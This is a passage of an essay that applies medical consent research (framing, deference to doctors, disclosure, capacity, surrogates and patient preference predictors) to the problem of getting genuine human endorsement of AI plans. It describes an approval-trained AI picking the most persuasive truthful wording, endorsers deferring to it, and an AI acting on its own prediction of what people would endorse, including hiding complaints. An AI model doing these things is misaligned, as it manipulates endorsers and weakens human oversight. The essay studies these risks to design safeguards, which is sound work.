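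A doctor can mislead a patient further by switching between relative and absolute risk. Suppose the stroke drug also raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 2%. For every 100 people who take it, one fewer has a stroke and one more has serious bleeding. The doctor can make the drug sound clearly worth taking by saying "It halves your risk of stroke and adds one percentage point to your risk of bleeding", or make it sound reckless by saying "It doubles your risk of bleeding and takes one percentage point off your risk of stroke".

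Even the absolute benefit can be described honestly in more than one way. A doctor can say that a drug prevents a heart attack in a few people, or that it delays heart attacks by a short time on average. American Medical News (2007) reported research in which consent rates differed between such descriptions. The researchers suspected that people preferred a chance of a large benefit to a small delay for everyone. Many participants said they would take the drug even though they hadn't understood the statistics.

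### What a standard format leaves open

The safest format gives the starting risk and the absolute change, and counts benefits and harms out of the same number of people. Deaths should appear as separate additions, as in the rewritten Milan experiment. Any verbal description should come with numbers, because a phrase such as "slightly reduce" means different things to different people, as the James Lind Library warns.

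Giving both survival and mortality figures also seems fair, though its effect is close to that of giving survival figures alone. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both chose surgery about as often as those who saw only survival figures, and more often than those who saw only mortality figures. This fits the Milan results. If mortality figures alone confuse people, adding survival figures may clear up the confusion.

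After the format is fixed, there are still choices about how much information to present and in what order. Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, controlled for framing and found that preferences could still change with the amount of data people saw. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* cites work on extremely premature babies suggesting only that the order of information may also affect parents and clinicians.

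Someone also has to decide whether to present a plan whole or in pieces. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices about money at the same time. In the first, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. In all, 73% made both choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When people saw the combined options, they always chose the better one. An official who approves a plan one part at a time could likewise end up with a plan she would have rejected if she had seen it whole.

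The default, meaning what happens if a person does nothing, can steer a choice however the options are described. "The plan starts on Friday unless you object" and "the plan starts on Friday if you approve" offer the same two options, but a busy official who doesn't reply has accepted the plan in the first case and rejected it in the second. Surgeons ordinarily can't treat a patient's failure to answer a letter as consent to an operation, and an endorsement standard shouldn't count silence as endorsement either.

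### When the explainer keeps the wording that works

A doctor has to use some wording, and one who says "90% survive" may be repeating her own teacher without ever having considered "10% die." To tell a wording that gets 76% agreement from one that gets 72%, she would need to try each on roughly a thousand patients. An AI that explains decisions to large numbers of people could make this comparison as an ordinary part of training.

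Suppose an AI has one bad plan and ten truthful ways to present it, which win endorsement from 40% of people, 44%, 48%, and so on up to 76%. If the AI picks a presentation at random, it wins 58% on average. If developers reward endorsements, training favours the presentations that win more of them, and the AI settles on the one that wins 76%. Approval has then risen by 18 percentage points, although the plan is no better. This can happen without the AI lying or anyone intending it.

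Ten presentations is not many, given how many ways a risk can be expressed. *Patients Prefer Pictures to Numbers* (2008) lists five kinds of statistic, each of which could appear as a percentage or a proportion, in positive or negative terms, and as a number or a picture. That allows up to 40 combinations, though some make little sense, and changing the order or emphasis would add more.

If two-thirds of people must endorse a plan, a randomly chosen presentation of the bad plan passes three times in ten, and the selected one passes every time. Developers could raise the threshold, but that only works if every plan gains about equally from selection, and the plans that gain most are those whose approval depends most on how the AI describes them. For example, a better plan might get between 62% and 70% approval depending on the presentation, and 66% on average. It would beat the bad plan by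 an average of 66% to 58% if presentations were chosen at random, but lose by 70% to 76% if the AI chose the presentation of each plan that won the most approval.

The explainer could get even more people to accept by learning which presentation persuades which person, since some people who reject the 76% version would accept one of the other nine. Doctors also tailor explanations to their patients for good reasons, so it would be hard to forbid tailoring altogether.

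*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* argues that framing effects aren't always mistakes, because rational people needn't respond identically to every logically equivalent description. A patient can learn something from the words her surgeon chooses. If he says "90% survive", she may reasonably guess that he thinks the operation is worth having. But this depends on the surgeon choosing his words because of what he believes about the operation. A listener would be wrong to draw the same conclusion from an AI's words if training has selected them for winning approval.

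### Whether good intentions would be enough

Ramana Kumar argues in *Consent across power differentials* (2024) that the problem remains even when the stronger party means well. He asks how someone with a great deal of control over another being could respect its wishes when the stronger party can manipulate any indicator of those wishes, "even inadvertently". In his example, a babysitter knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each setting, so by choosing the setting, the babysitter more or less chooses what the child will say she wants.

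Kumar thinks one round of information followed by one agreement is too simple a model. The weaker party also needs room to change her mind, and recourse when she realises something later. He suggests the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power and make decisions jointly, but he doubts anyone can remove the difference completely and says he has no full answer.

Someone can predict a person's choice without controlling it. If the child would ask for the park however the babysitter raised the subject, the park is her choice, even if he predicted it. Kumar's argument is strongest where the answer changes with the presentation, and experiments can estimate how often that happens. In the ten-presentation example, at least 36 people in 100 would accept the plan under the best presentation and refuse it under the worst. Kumar could fairly reply that the stronger party may also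 decide which presentations anyone tests.

His readers suggested several solutions. One wanted a superintelligent AI to build an accurate model of them, correct it whenever it predicted wrongly, and then negotiate with that model as an equal. Another objected that many people are hard to model and don't have settled wishes to discover. Another problem is that an accurate model of a person is what an explainer would need to find the wording that persuades her.

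Another reader compared the problem with that of powerful people who sincerely don't want flatterers around them, and whose flatterers learn not to sound like flatterers. It seems to me that training works the same way. If developers penalise explanations that sound manipulative, some of the explanations they get will manipulate people without sounding like it.

In a further reply, a reader accepted the conclusion that Kumar was trying to avoid. The reader argued that consent assumes a person is the best judge of her own welfare, so a superintelligence that truly cared about people should ask them when they can understand the options and otherwise protect them without asking. A good babysitter may behave this way, but the approach gives up on endorsement for exactly the decisions that people can't judge unaided, and someone would still need another way to find out whether the AI cared.

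### Keeping the wording out of the explainer's hands

If an endorsement standard lets the AI choose how to present its decisions, approval will probably rise over time whether or not the decisions improve. The rise could be small if real decisions resist framing, as the breast cancer decisions seemed to. But *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* includes a study in which wording swayed people when they relied on the data in front of them rather than on their own experience. People judging an unfamiliar AI decision may have no experience to rely on, so the rise could be larger. Experiments on AI persuasion can measure how much an AI gains by choosing its words.

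The simplest protection is for someone other than the explainer to set the format, including the order of the options and what happens if nobody answers, before the AI proposes anything. The AI would then fill in the facts. This works best for decisions that resemble each other, such as a series of ambulance plans, and less well for a new kind of decision.

Developers could also write several accurate presentations, assign them to people at random, and publish the approval rate for each. Approval of the bad plan in the example would range from 40% to 76%, a clear sign that it depends on the wording. If a plan had to win at least 60% approval under every presentation, the bad plan would fail and the better plan, whose lowest rate is 62%, would pass. This rule would become too strict if an opponent could keep searching for the most off-putting wording, since a gloomy enough account can make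 almost any good plan sound dangerous.

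## Separating agreement from deference to the expert

A patient can read a fair account of his options, pass a test on it, and then have the operation because his surgeon told him to. He is deferring, which means agreeing because the expert recommends it, without judging the reasons. Neutral wording and comprehension tests don't catch deference, because the patient hasn't misunderstood anything. Outwardly, his consent looks the same as that of a patient who weighed the reasons and found them convincing.

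### How much a recommendation changes the choice

Men with prostate cancer that hasn't spread can choose surgery, radiation or active surveillance, in which doctors keep testing the cancer instead of treating it right away. Surgery and radiation can cause impotence and urinary problems. Surveillance spares a man those side effects but may leave him anxious. The right choice depends partly on whether he minds the side effects or the anxiety more.

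Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017), in *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*, followed men through the choice of treatment at four American veterans' hospitals. Each man received a decision aid and, before seeing a urologist, said which treatments he thought he might have if he turned out to have cancer. The researchers recorded the appointments and later learned which treatment 211 of the men had received.

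When the urologist recommended surgery or radiation, 82% of the men had one of these treatments, compared with only 5% when the urologist recommended surveillance. The men's earlier preferences, anxiety about cancer and interest in sex did not predict their treatment. The recommendations followed the patient's age and tumour grade, and had no detectable connection with what he had said he wanted. Urologists asked how important sex was to the patient in only 12% of appointments, although most of them explained all three treatments very thoroughly.

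This doesn't prove that the men deferred to their urologists. They gave their preferences before they knew they had cancer, and a man may sensibly change his mind when he learns that his tumour is the more dangerous kind. His urologist would recommend treatment for the same reason. The recommendation still strongly predicted the treatment after Scherr and colleagues allowed for age and tumour grade, but the urologists may have persuaded the men with good arguments. Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions* reports a later study with much the same result. Patients in that study were satisfied and felt little conflict about their decisions, which could mean either that their doctors had taken their preferences into account or that deferring is comfortable.

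*Relationships as Medicine*, a study of 1,166 men with prostate cancer, found that a recommendation's influence depended on the quality of the relationship between doctor and patient. This points more towards deference, because the medical case for surgery is no stronger when a man likes his surgeon, though a surgeon he likes may also explain that case better.

An experiment can separate deference from agreement by having a doctor recommend an option that good arguments don't support. In *The Role of Physicians’ Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002) gave 102 volunteers imaginary medical decisions in which one option was obviously better for their health. The doctor recommended that option in some versions, recommended against it in others, and made no recommendation in the rest. The recommendations significantly changed what people chose.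 *The impact of a physician’s recommendation and gender on informed decision making* also cites evidence that patients may choose a recommended treatment even when it is less promising for them.

The volunteers may not have been foolish. A patient whose doctor recommends an apparently worse treatment could reasonably suspect that the doctor knows something she doesn't. But then her agreement rests on reasons she is only guessing at.

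### Disagreeing without saying so

Some patients who go along with a recommendation privately disagree with it. In *Communicating With Physicians About Medical Decisions*, Adams, Elwyn and colleagues (2012) asked 1,340 patients over 40 to imagine choosing a treatment for heart disease. About 93% said they would ask questions and 94% said they would discuss their preferences, but only 14% said they would tell the doctor they disagreed if the recommendation conflicted with those preferences.

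Most of them (79%) felt able to disagree. Among those who wouldn't, 52% worried it might interfere with the care they wanted, 47% feared the doctor would see them as difficult, and 40% thought it would damage the relationship. Education and income made no difference. The 14% figure probably understates willingness to disagree a little, because the researchers counted people near the middle of the scale as unwilling. Still, a patient who asks good questions and talks about what she wants would impress anyone checking the quality of her consent, even if she were hiding an objection.

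Frosch, May and colleagues (2012), in *Authoritarian physicians and patients' fear of being labeled 'difficult' among key obstacles*, heard similar fears in six focus groups with 48 people around San Francisco. Even relatively affluent and well-educated participants felt they had to defer. According to the passage that Health Populi quotes, they knew they might need the doctor again and felt dependent on his good will. Softness (2012), in *Patients fear “rocking the boat” in doctors’ visits*, adds that many felt like scolded children.

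*Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients* surveyed 406 outpatients in Ethiopia, 87% of whom said they go along with their care provider's advice even if they disagree with it.

An official who judges an AI's plans doesn't need the AI's good will, but she may need her employer's. An employer who has paid for the system may be unhappy if she often rejects its plans.

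### Preferring that the doctor decide

Other patients defer because they want to. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* cites a study of just over 2,000 Americans with chronic conditions, 69% of whom preferred to leave care decisions to their doctor. By contrast, *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* (Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 5.5% of 7,169 men with prostate cancer preferred a passive role, while 62.2% wanted to decide together with the doctor.

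The studies differed in their questions as well as their patients. The American patients only had to agree or disagree with a statement about leaving decisions to the doctor. The men with prostate cancer could choose a shared role, and most people seem to like a middle option when offered one. *Congruence between patients’ preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, also found that people preferred a passive role more often when researchers asked about decisions in general than when they asked about a particular treatment.

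In a national survey, Levinson and colleagues (2005) asked American adults separately about different parts of medical decisions. Nearly all wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask for their opinions, but about half preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. Studies in *Shared decision making in surgery* found the same combination among colorectal cancer and spine surgery patients. Some breast cancer patients wanted guidance because they didn't trust their ability to decide. So a patient can be well informed, and be glad to be, without intending to use the information to judge the recommendation.

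### Warning people about the expert's interests

Doctors sometimes profit from what they recommend, for instance when they own part of a clinic they refer patients to. The usual remedy is for the doctor to disclose the interest, so that patients can discount the advice. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) tested this remedy in an experiment with dice.

For the first experiment, they recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a chooser. The chooser picked one of two die rolls, A or B, and won the prize that matched the number rolled. Roll A had the better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Most advisers would get a roll of their own only if the chooser took B, so most of them recommended B. Some of these advisers had to disclose that incentive in writing. All the choosers saw all the prizes before deciding.

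Among choosers whose advisers had this incentive and recommended B, 53% took it when the adviser did not disclose the incentive, and 81% when the adviser did. People who read the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but took the advice more often. When Sah and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger prizes, the figures were 36% and 82%.

Their explanation is that "I gain if you choose B" comes across as "please choose B", and it is awkward to refuse someone who is standing there. They call this the panhandler effect. In another experiment, they varied how the chooser learned about the incentive. When the adviser disclosed it, 92% took the worse roll. When the chooser read it in a note instead, 72% took the worse roll if the adviser knew about the note, and 47% if the adviser didn't. That fits the explanation well, because refusing is easiest when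 the adviser won't see it as refusing a favour.

The choosers had all the facts and would have passed any comprehension test. On average they rated roll A as more attractive, but most of those who read an adviser's disclosure still chose roll B.

In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) reported four more experiments, three of them using medical scenarios, and proposed another source of pressure. Once a doctor has disclosed a financial interest, a patient may worry that refusing the doctor's advice will look like an accusation of corruption.

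Disclosure doesn't always lower trust, however. In Sah, Malaviya and Thompson's *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (2018), readers took a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and found the blogger more persuasive, though the effect weakened when they thought about the disclosure carefully. In Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel's *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (2016), patients trusted surgeons more, and had surgery more often, after the surgeons told them that surgeons tend to favour surgery. Sah's *The paradox of disclosure* (2023) accepts that disclosure can either lower or raise trust. Perhaps the result depends on whether the disclosure sounds like a plea or a sign of expertise.

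These results are less secure than the large percentages suggest. Participants gave up a better chance of a gift card to please a stranger, which is far less serious than having the wrong operation, and even the largest prize was only a $50 voucher. The studies also share an author, so independent replications would help. Still, the results suggest that disclosure by the AI itself is a weak safeguard. An endorser probably won't feel sorry for an AI that loses a reward. But if the AI says frankly that its developers trained it to win approval, its next recommendation might be more convincing, so the warning should come from someone else.

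### Trust and abandonment

People often defer to experts, and they are usually right to. Most people who take an antibiotic couldn't assess the trials behind it, and they would do worse if they tried. The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argued in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that consent cannot replace trust. In their view, patients need to place trust intelligently, which requires evidence that a doctor is honest, competent and reliable. A patient who can't follow the case for a drug may still be able to judge whether her doctor answers questions honestly.

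*Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* proposes letting patients who want to hand over decisions appoint a doctor to make them. A patient who does this has still decided who will choose for her. That seems perfectly good authorisation, and better than agreement from someone afraid of annoying the surgeon.

Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught law at Yale, took nearly the opposite view in *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* (1984). He thought that doctors had long used patients' trust as a reason not to talk to them, especially about how uncertain medicine is, and that this left patients abandoned. The urologists lend him some support, because a man who trusts his urologist to pick what is best for him assumes that the urologist knows what he cares about, and the urologists rarely asked. A patient also can't assume that her doctor is recommending what he would choose in her place, as Ubel,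 Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) reported in *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*.

Manson and O'Neill's argument is stronger on medical facts, and Katz's is stronger on values. A surgeon's record can show that he removes prostates safely, but it can't show whether a particular man would rather keep his sex life and live with the cancer.

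Deferring to an expert adds no check on the expert's judgment, even when deferring is wise. Suppose a doctor's recommendations are right 90% of the time. If 1,000 patients defer to him, they accept 900 good recommendations and 100 bad ones, and we learn nothing from their agreement that his record hadn't already shown. Suppose instead that they judge for themselves, catching half of the bad recommendations and wrongly rejecting a tenth of the good ones. They accept 810 good recommendations and 50 bad ones, so about 94% of what they accept is right. Their agreement is then some evidence that a recommendation is right, but they have turned down 90 good treatments to avoid 50 bad ones. Whether this is better than deferring depends on how much harm the bad ones would have done.

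### Ways to get an independent judgement

The obvious method is to ask people what they think before the expert recommends anything. In *Does it matter whether physicians' recommendations are given early or late*, Hamann, Kissling and Mendel (2016) tried this with 208 patients with schizophrenia who were about to leave German psychiatric hospitals. The patients chose between two imaginary drugs that worked equally well but had different side effects, such as tiredness or a dry mouth. Some patients received a written note that their doctor recommended drug A, which most patients in a small pretest had liked less.

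| When the advice came | Patients | Finally chose drug A |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 69 | 42% |
| Together with the description of the drugs | 70 | 51% |
| After the patient had stated a choice | 69 | 71% |

Stating a choice first made patients more likely to follow the advice. Of the 47 who had first chosen drug B, 27 switched. Hamann and colleagues suggest that the advice may have carried more authority because it came after the choice, or that people are most influenced by what they hear last. A patient who chooses one drug and then hears her doctor recommend the other could easily take this as a correction. The choice was hypothetical, though, and the pretest was a poor guide to what patients would choose without advice. The researchers had expected only about 20% to choose drug A.

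Asking people for their choice before advising them may still be worthwhile if the first answer is recorded. In the group that received late advice, 32% chose drug A before they heard the recommendation and 71% chose it in the end. Anyone who saw only the final figure would have thought the drug was popular. An endorsement standard could record people's opinions before they learn which option the AI prefers. If a plan gets majority support only afterwards, the AI's recommendation probably produced much of that support.

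The expert could also withhold the recommendation altogether. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* notes that patients without a recommendation can be less satisfied and less certain, although Hamann and colleagues found no significant difference in either. A bigger problem is that experts struggle to hide their preferences. In *Decision Making about Localized Esophageal Cancer Treatment*, about half of the clinicians explicitly advised chemotherapy and radiation followed by surgery, often at the start of the consultation. Some hinted at it, and one nurse called it the "most ideal" treatment according to guidelines. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* describes how doctors who list several options can still steer the patient by ruling some out or arguing for one. An AI that submits a single plan for approval has already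 recommended it. To withhold its preference, it would have to submit several plans without ranking them, and someone would have to check that it hadn't described its preferred plan more favourably than the others.

Second opinions have better evidence behind them, at least as a way to expose disagreement. *Two specialists, two recommendations* (Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues, 2022) studied men with prostate cancer who saw both a urologist and a radiation oncologist. The two specialists disagreed about the same man more often than they agreed, and each tended to favour the treatment that their own specialty provides. 35% of the men had a treatment that only one of the two had recommended. Those men could not defer to both experts, though they could still have gone with the doctor they liked better. A second urologist might have been much less useful, since he would probably have leaned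 towards surgery too. A second AI with similar training might be much less useful for the same reason, since it would probably lean the same way as the first.

Privacy and time to reconsider help when the pressure comes from another person. In a further dice experiment by Sah and colleagues, 88% of choosers took the worse roll in front of an adviser who had recommended it and disclosed an interest in it. After the adviser left and the choosers could change their minds, the figure fell to 50%. Privacy did not remove all of the pressure, however. Among people who made their only decision in private, 59% took the worse roll after a disclosure, compared with 15% without one.

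When the adviser had not disclosed an interest, 28% of participants took the worse roll in public, and none of them changed their minds in private. They may have believed the advice. A cooling-off period does little for people who sincerely trust the expert, and sincere trust is probably the response a very capable AI would produce most often. Participants also reconsidered after minutes rather than days, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of privacy than about the effect of reflection.

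Refusing should also be easy, and Adams and colleagues call for testing ways to give patients explicit permission to disagree. In the review of surgical decisions, breast cancer patients said that being able to refuse made them feel that they owned the surgeon's decision. That feeling is good for patients, but it doesn't help them catch errors in the decision.

It may be more useful to measure deference directly, with a test modeled on Gurmankin's experiment. The people running the system could occasionally have the AI recommend a plainly worse option, which they would not carry out, and count how many endorsers approve it. If most do, their approval of the real plans is only weak evidence that those plans are good.

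### When the expert is nearly always right

Suppose an AI's plans are right 99% of the time. Endorsers who judge 1,000 plans for themselves, with the same skill as the patients in the earlier example, will reject five bad plans and 99 good ones. They and their employers will soon notice that overruling the AI is usually a mistake, so deferring to it will become the sensible policy, and more so as the AI improves.

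Now suppose that the endorsers judge one plan in ten for themselves and defer on the rest. They let through nine or ten of the ten bad plans. A plan has a 99% chance of being right before endorsement and about a 99.04% chance after it. So as an AI's record improves, approval rates should rise while each approval gives less evidence about the plan. Research on over-reliance on AI advice can test how far people behave this way.

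The record may also mislead them. It can include only decisions whose results somebody was able to check, and an AI that is right about those may be wrong about a new kind of decision. Counting past endorsements as successes would be even worse, because people who deferred to the AI because of its good record would be keeping that record good by endorsing its decisions.

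## When the person cannot understand the decision

A patient who lets his urologist choose for him could usually have weighed the options himself, but no explanation will enable a patient in a coma to do so. When explanation can't produce understanding, doctors can't treat the patient's agreement as sufficient. Someone with advanced dementia may nod and sign the form for a gallbladder operation, but the signature doesn't give the surgeon permission to operate.

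### How doctors judge capacity

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso divided decision-making capacity into four abilities. The woman with gallstones has to understand what her surgeon tells her about the operation. She also has to appreciate that this information applies to her, and she fails to if she can recite the risks but insists that the scan shows somebody else's gallbladder. She has to reason about her options by comparing them in light of what she wants. Finally, she has to communicate a choice and keep to it long enough for someone to act on it.

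Doctors judge these abilities for one decision at a time. A man with mild dementia may be able to refuse a flu vaccination but not to choose between two cancer treatments. In *The Heart of the Matter*, Burton, Clayville and colleagues apply medical ideas about autonomy to technology. They say doctors presume that adults have capacity, except for groups such as dementia patients, sedated people and prisoners. These exceptions are too broad, because many people with dementia can still make some decisions, and a prisoner's problem is usually pressure rather than inability.

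A doctor usually assesses capacity in conversation, asking the patient what is wrong with her, what the treatment would do, what might happen without it, and why she prefers one option. Grisso and Appelbaum developed a structured interview that scores each ability separately. It has no pass mark, so the doctor still has to decide how much ability the particular choice requires. A foolish choice doesn't prove incapacity, because capable people are free to make foolish choices.

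Burton and colleagues point out that these rules protect patients, because a doctor can't talk a confused person into an operation and treat the agreement as consent. But a doctor who questioned capacity only when patients refused his advice would take the power to refuse away from the people trying to use it.

### What replaces the patient's permission

Doctors look first for an advance directive, a document in which the patient, while still capable, said what treatment she would want or who should decide for her. I.M. Matters' *Nearly one-third of older adults need end-of-life decisions made but lack ability* (2010) reported on 3,746 people aged 60 or over who had died. About 30% had needed treatment decisions near the end of life but could no longer make them, and most of those with directives got the care they had specified. These findings come from people who answered on behalf of the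 dead, so some answers may reflect what they wished had happened.

Most people never write an advance directive, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that existing directives often don't fit the situation that arises. For example, a woman may have refused a ventilator if she were in a coma, but not said whether she would want antibiotics for pneumonia if she had dementia.

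When there is no usable directive, a surrogate, usually a close relative, makes a substituted judgement by choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what she would have decided if able, and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. If nobody can tell what she would have wanted, the decision is based on her best interests, meaning whatever is best for her overall well-being.

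In an emergency there may be no time to find a relative. *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, from the Technical University of Munich, explains that doctors then act in the patient's best interests. Judge Cardozo's 1914 opinion made an exception to the consent requirement for such emergencies.

Patients who can't consent may still have views. Menon and colleagues explain that American guidelines require doctors to seek such a patient's assent alongside a guardian's consent. For example, a doctor tells a seven-year-old what the needle is for and asks whether she is ready, but her parents authorise the injection. If she screams, he has a reason to stop and explain again, but her agreement tells him very little about whether the injection is a good idea.

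### How well relatives predict

Researchers can't ask a man in a coma whether his wife correctly guessed what treatment he would want, so they ask people who are capable of making their own decisions to consider imaginary situations. In one scenario, a man imagines that a stroke has left him in a coma for months, breathing by machine and unlikely to wake. He says whether he would want doctors to try to revive him if his heart stopped, and his wife separately predicts his answer.

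In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted the patient's wishes correctly about 68% of the time. Those chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which such discussion was associated with much better predictions. Several studies found that physicians did worse than relatives.

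*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz et al., 2007) then compared surrogates with a simple rule based on what most Americans say they want. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. It uses no information about the individual patient, not even age. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures exceed the earlier 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

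*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of stroke decisions, helps explain how people who love a patient can predict the patient's choices no better than a rule does. In one scenario, 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment.

| | Patient would accept the drug | Patient would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicted acceptance | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted refusal | 4 | 1 |

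The surrogates predicted correctly for 96% of the patients. Always predicting "yes" would have been correct for 97.5%, because 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug. The surrogates identified only one of the five who would have refused. Those five most needed someone who knew them, since routine care would have given the other 195 what they wanted.

Some surrogates may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to their preferences. For example, a wife may ask for another week of treatment even though she knows her husband would have refused it.

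Patients' own preferences can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so even a perfect record of what someone once wanted could be out of date. Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008) concluded in *Substituted Judgment* that the evidence undermines the moral basis of the practice. It certainly undermines the idea that a surrogate's decision amounts to the patient's own. Relatives may still be the right people to decide, for instance because the patient wanted them to.

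### Predicting the patient with a language model

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed using AI to better predict patients' preferences. They begin with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose brain was badly damaged by a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

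Earp and colleagues would take an existing language model and train it further on material about S, such as her emails, blog posts and medical records. Other people could prepare for their own incapacity by answering questions about imaginary treatments or making a series of hard choices in an app. Doctors and relatives would then use the model to estimate what the patient would want, how strongly she would want it, and how much say she would want her family to have. At least at first, the prediction would inform the surrogates' decision rather than replace it.

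Some critics object that a machine can't appreciate a person's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If S had told her husband last month that she would refuse tube feeding, he could report her wishes correctly without understanding her reasons. This reply works well if the aim is to find out what she wanted, but less well if a surrogate also has to extend her reasons to a situation she never considered.

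Marchegiani (2026) poses a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If S's writings show what she would want, her family should read them directly, because training a model on them discards the date, the audience and whether she was joking. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's writing, in a style that sounds like hers. Marchegiani prefers software that finds relevant passages and quotes them, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

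That seems safer, because the family can see when there is little evidence. But S may have left forty faint hints and no clear statement. Her relatives would then have to combine the hints, which people seem to do badly. The software would also select which passages they saw, so it could mislead them by leaving something out.

There are few tests so far. Georg Starke, an earlier critic of the proposal, built a related predictor with colleagues, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. All three versions were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. The predictor was not a language model trained on one person's writing, and its overall accuracy doesn't show how well it identified people with unusual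 wishes.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 examples of a person's choices about who should receive a kidney. This brought little or no systematic improvement in the models' predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples was right about 82% of the time when it had to pick a recipient, so the examples contained information that the language models failed to use. The language models were given the examples only in a prompt, and further training might work better.

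*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the National University of Singapore's medical school, claims 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. It doesn't give the number of participants or specify whether they answered before seeing the prototype's suggestion. If they answered afterwards, some of the agreement could be deference to the prototype. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

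They also concede that nobody can fully validate such a predictor. The patient can't confirm its answer while she is incapacitated, and if she dies she never will. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. They reply that every method has this problem, including asking relatives. That is a fair defence against critics who would rather ask relatives, but it doesn't make the prediction easier to check.

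Using the model to draft an advance directive while S was well would avoid much of the difficulty, because she could correct the draft and give real approval. Funer and Hempeler (2026) similarly want more investment in digital tools that help people write directives. Working through concrete cases can also change what people think they want. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 9 of 15 people revised at least one preference while training an AI agent to make such decisions for them.

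### The confused golem

Abram Demski, who imagined the robot that acts only with informed consent, also imagined a confused golem. It hates every moment of its existence but thinks that it loves life, and it wants to go on living. If it thought for long enough, it might realise that it would prefer not to exist, but it is far from realising this. Demski holds that respecting the golem's autonomy means not killing it. Someone might discuss with the golem what it wants, but shouldn't try to persuade it that it wants to die.

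The golem endorses staying alive, but under better conditions, with enough time and honesty, it would endorse the opposite. Anyone who acts on a prediction of that better-informed answer overrules the golem, whereas a surrogate who predicts what a patient in a coma would want does not overrule the patient, who has no present opinion. Similarly, if an official has just rejected an AI's plan and someone implements it because she would have approved it after another year of thought, they are overruling her.

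Several proposals for AI, including Christiano's idealised reflection and the amplified oversight of Shah and colleagues, refer to what people would endorse under better conditions. Nobody can give that endorsement directly. People can get closer to it with help, but where they still fall short, someone has to predict what they would have said.

When no person understands a decision, the best available predictor of whether people would endorse it may be the AI that proposed it. A surgeon would be in a similar position if he could operate on unconscious patients whenever he predicted that they would have agreed. Relatives have noticed a similar danger. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of predictors, but they wanted to control how doctors used them, and a major worry was that hospitals might use them to deny expensive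 care. The imaginary city-planning AI that hid residents' complaints also relied on its own prediction of what they would endorse.

A separate predictor would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but a high accuracy score wouldn't show that it was useful. Suppose fully informed people would approve 195 of an AI's 200 plans. A predictor that always predicts approval is right 97.5% of the time, like the imaginary surrogate in the stroke study, but it never stops a bad plan. Developers should therefore ask how many of the five rejections a predictor correctly predicts.

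Researchers could test an AI predictor on decisions that are difficult but learnable. It would first predict what people will say about a plan once they understand it, and those people would then study the plan for two weeks and answer. Good results would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show that the predictor also works on plans nobody could understand even in two years. Surrogates were about ten points more accurate in the easier medical scenarios than overall, so results on learnable decisions could also overstate an AI predictor's accuracy on harder ones.

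### A rule for decisions beyond the endorsers

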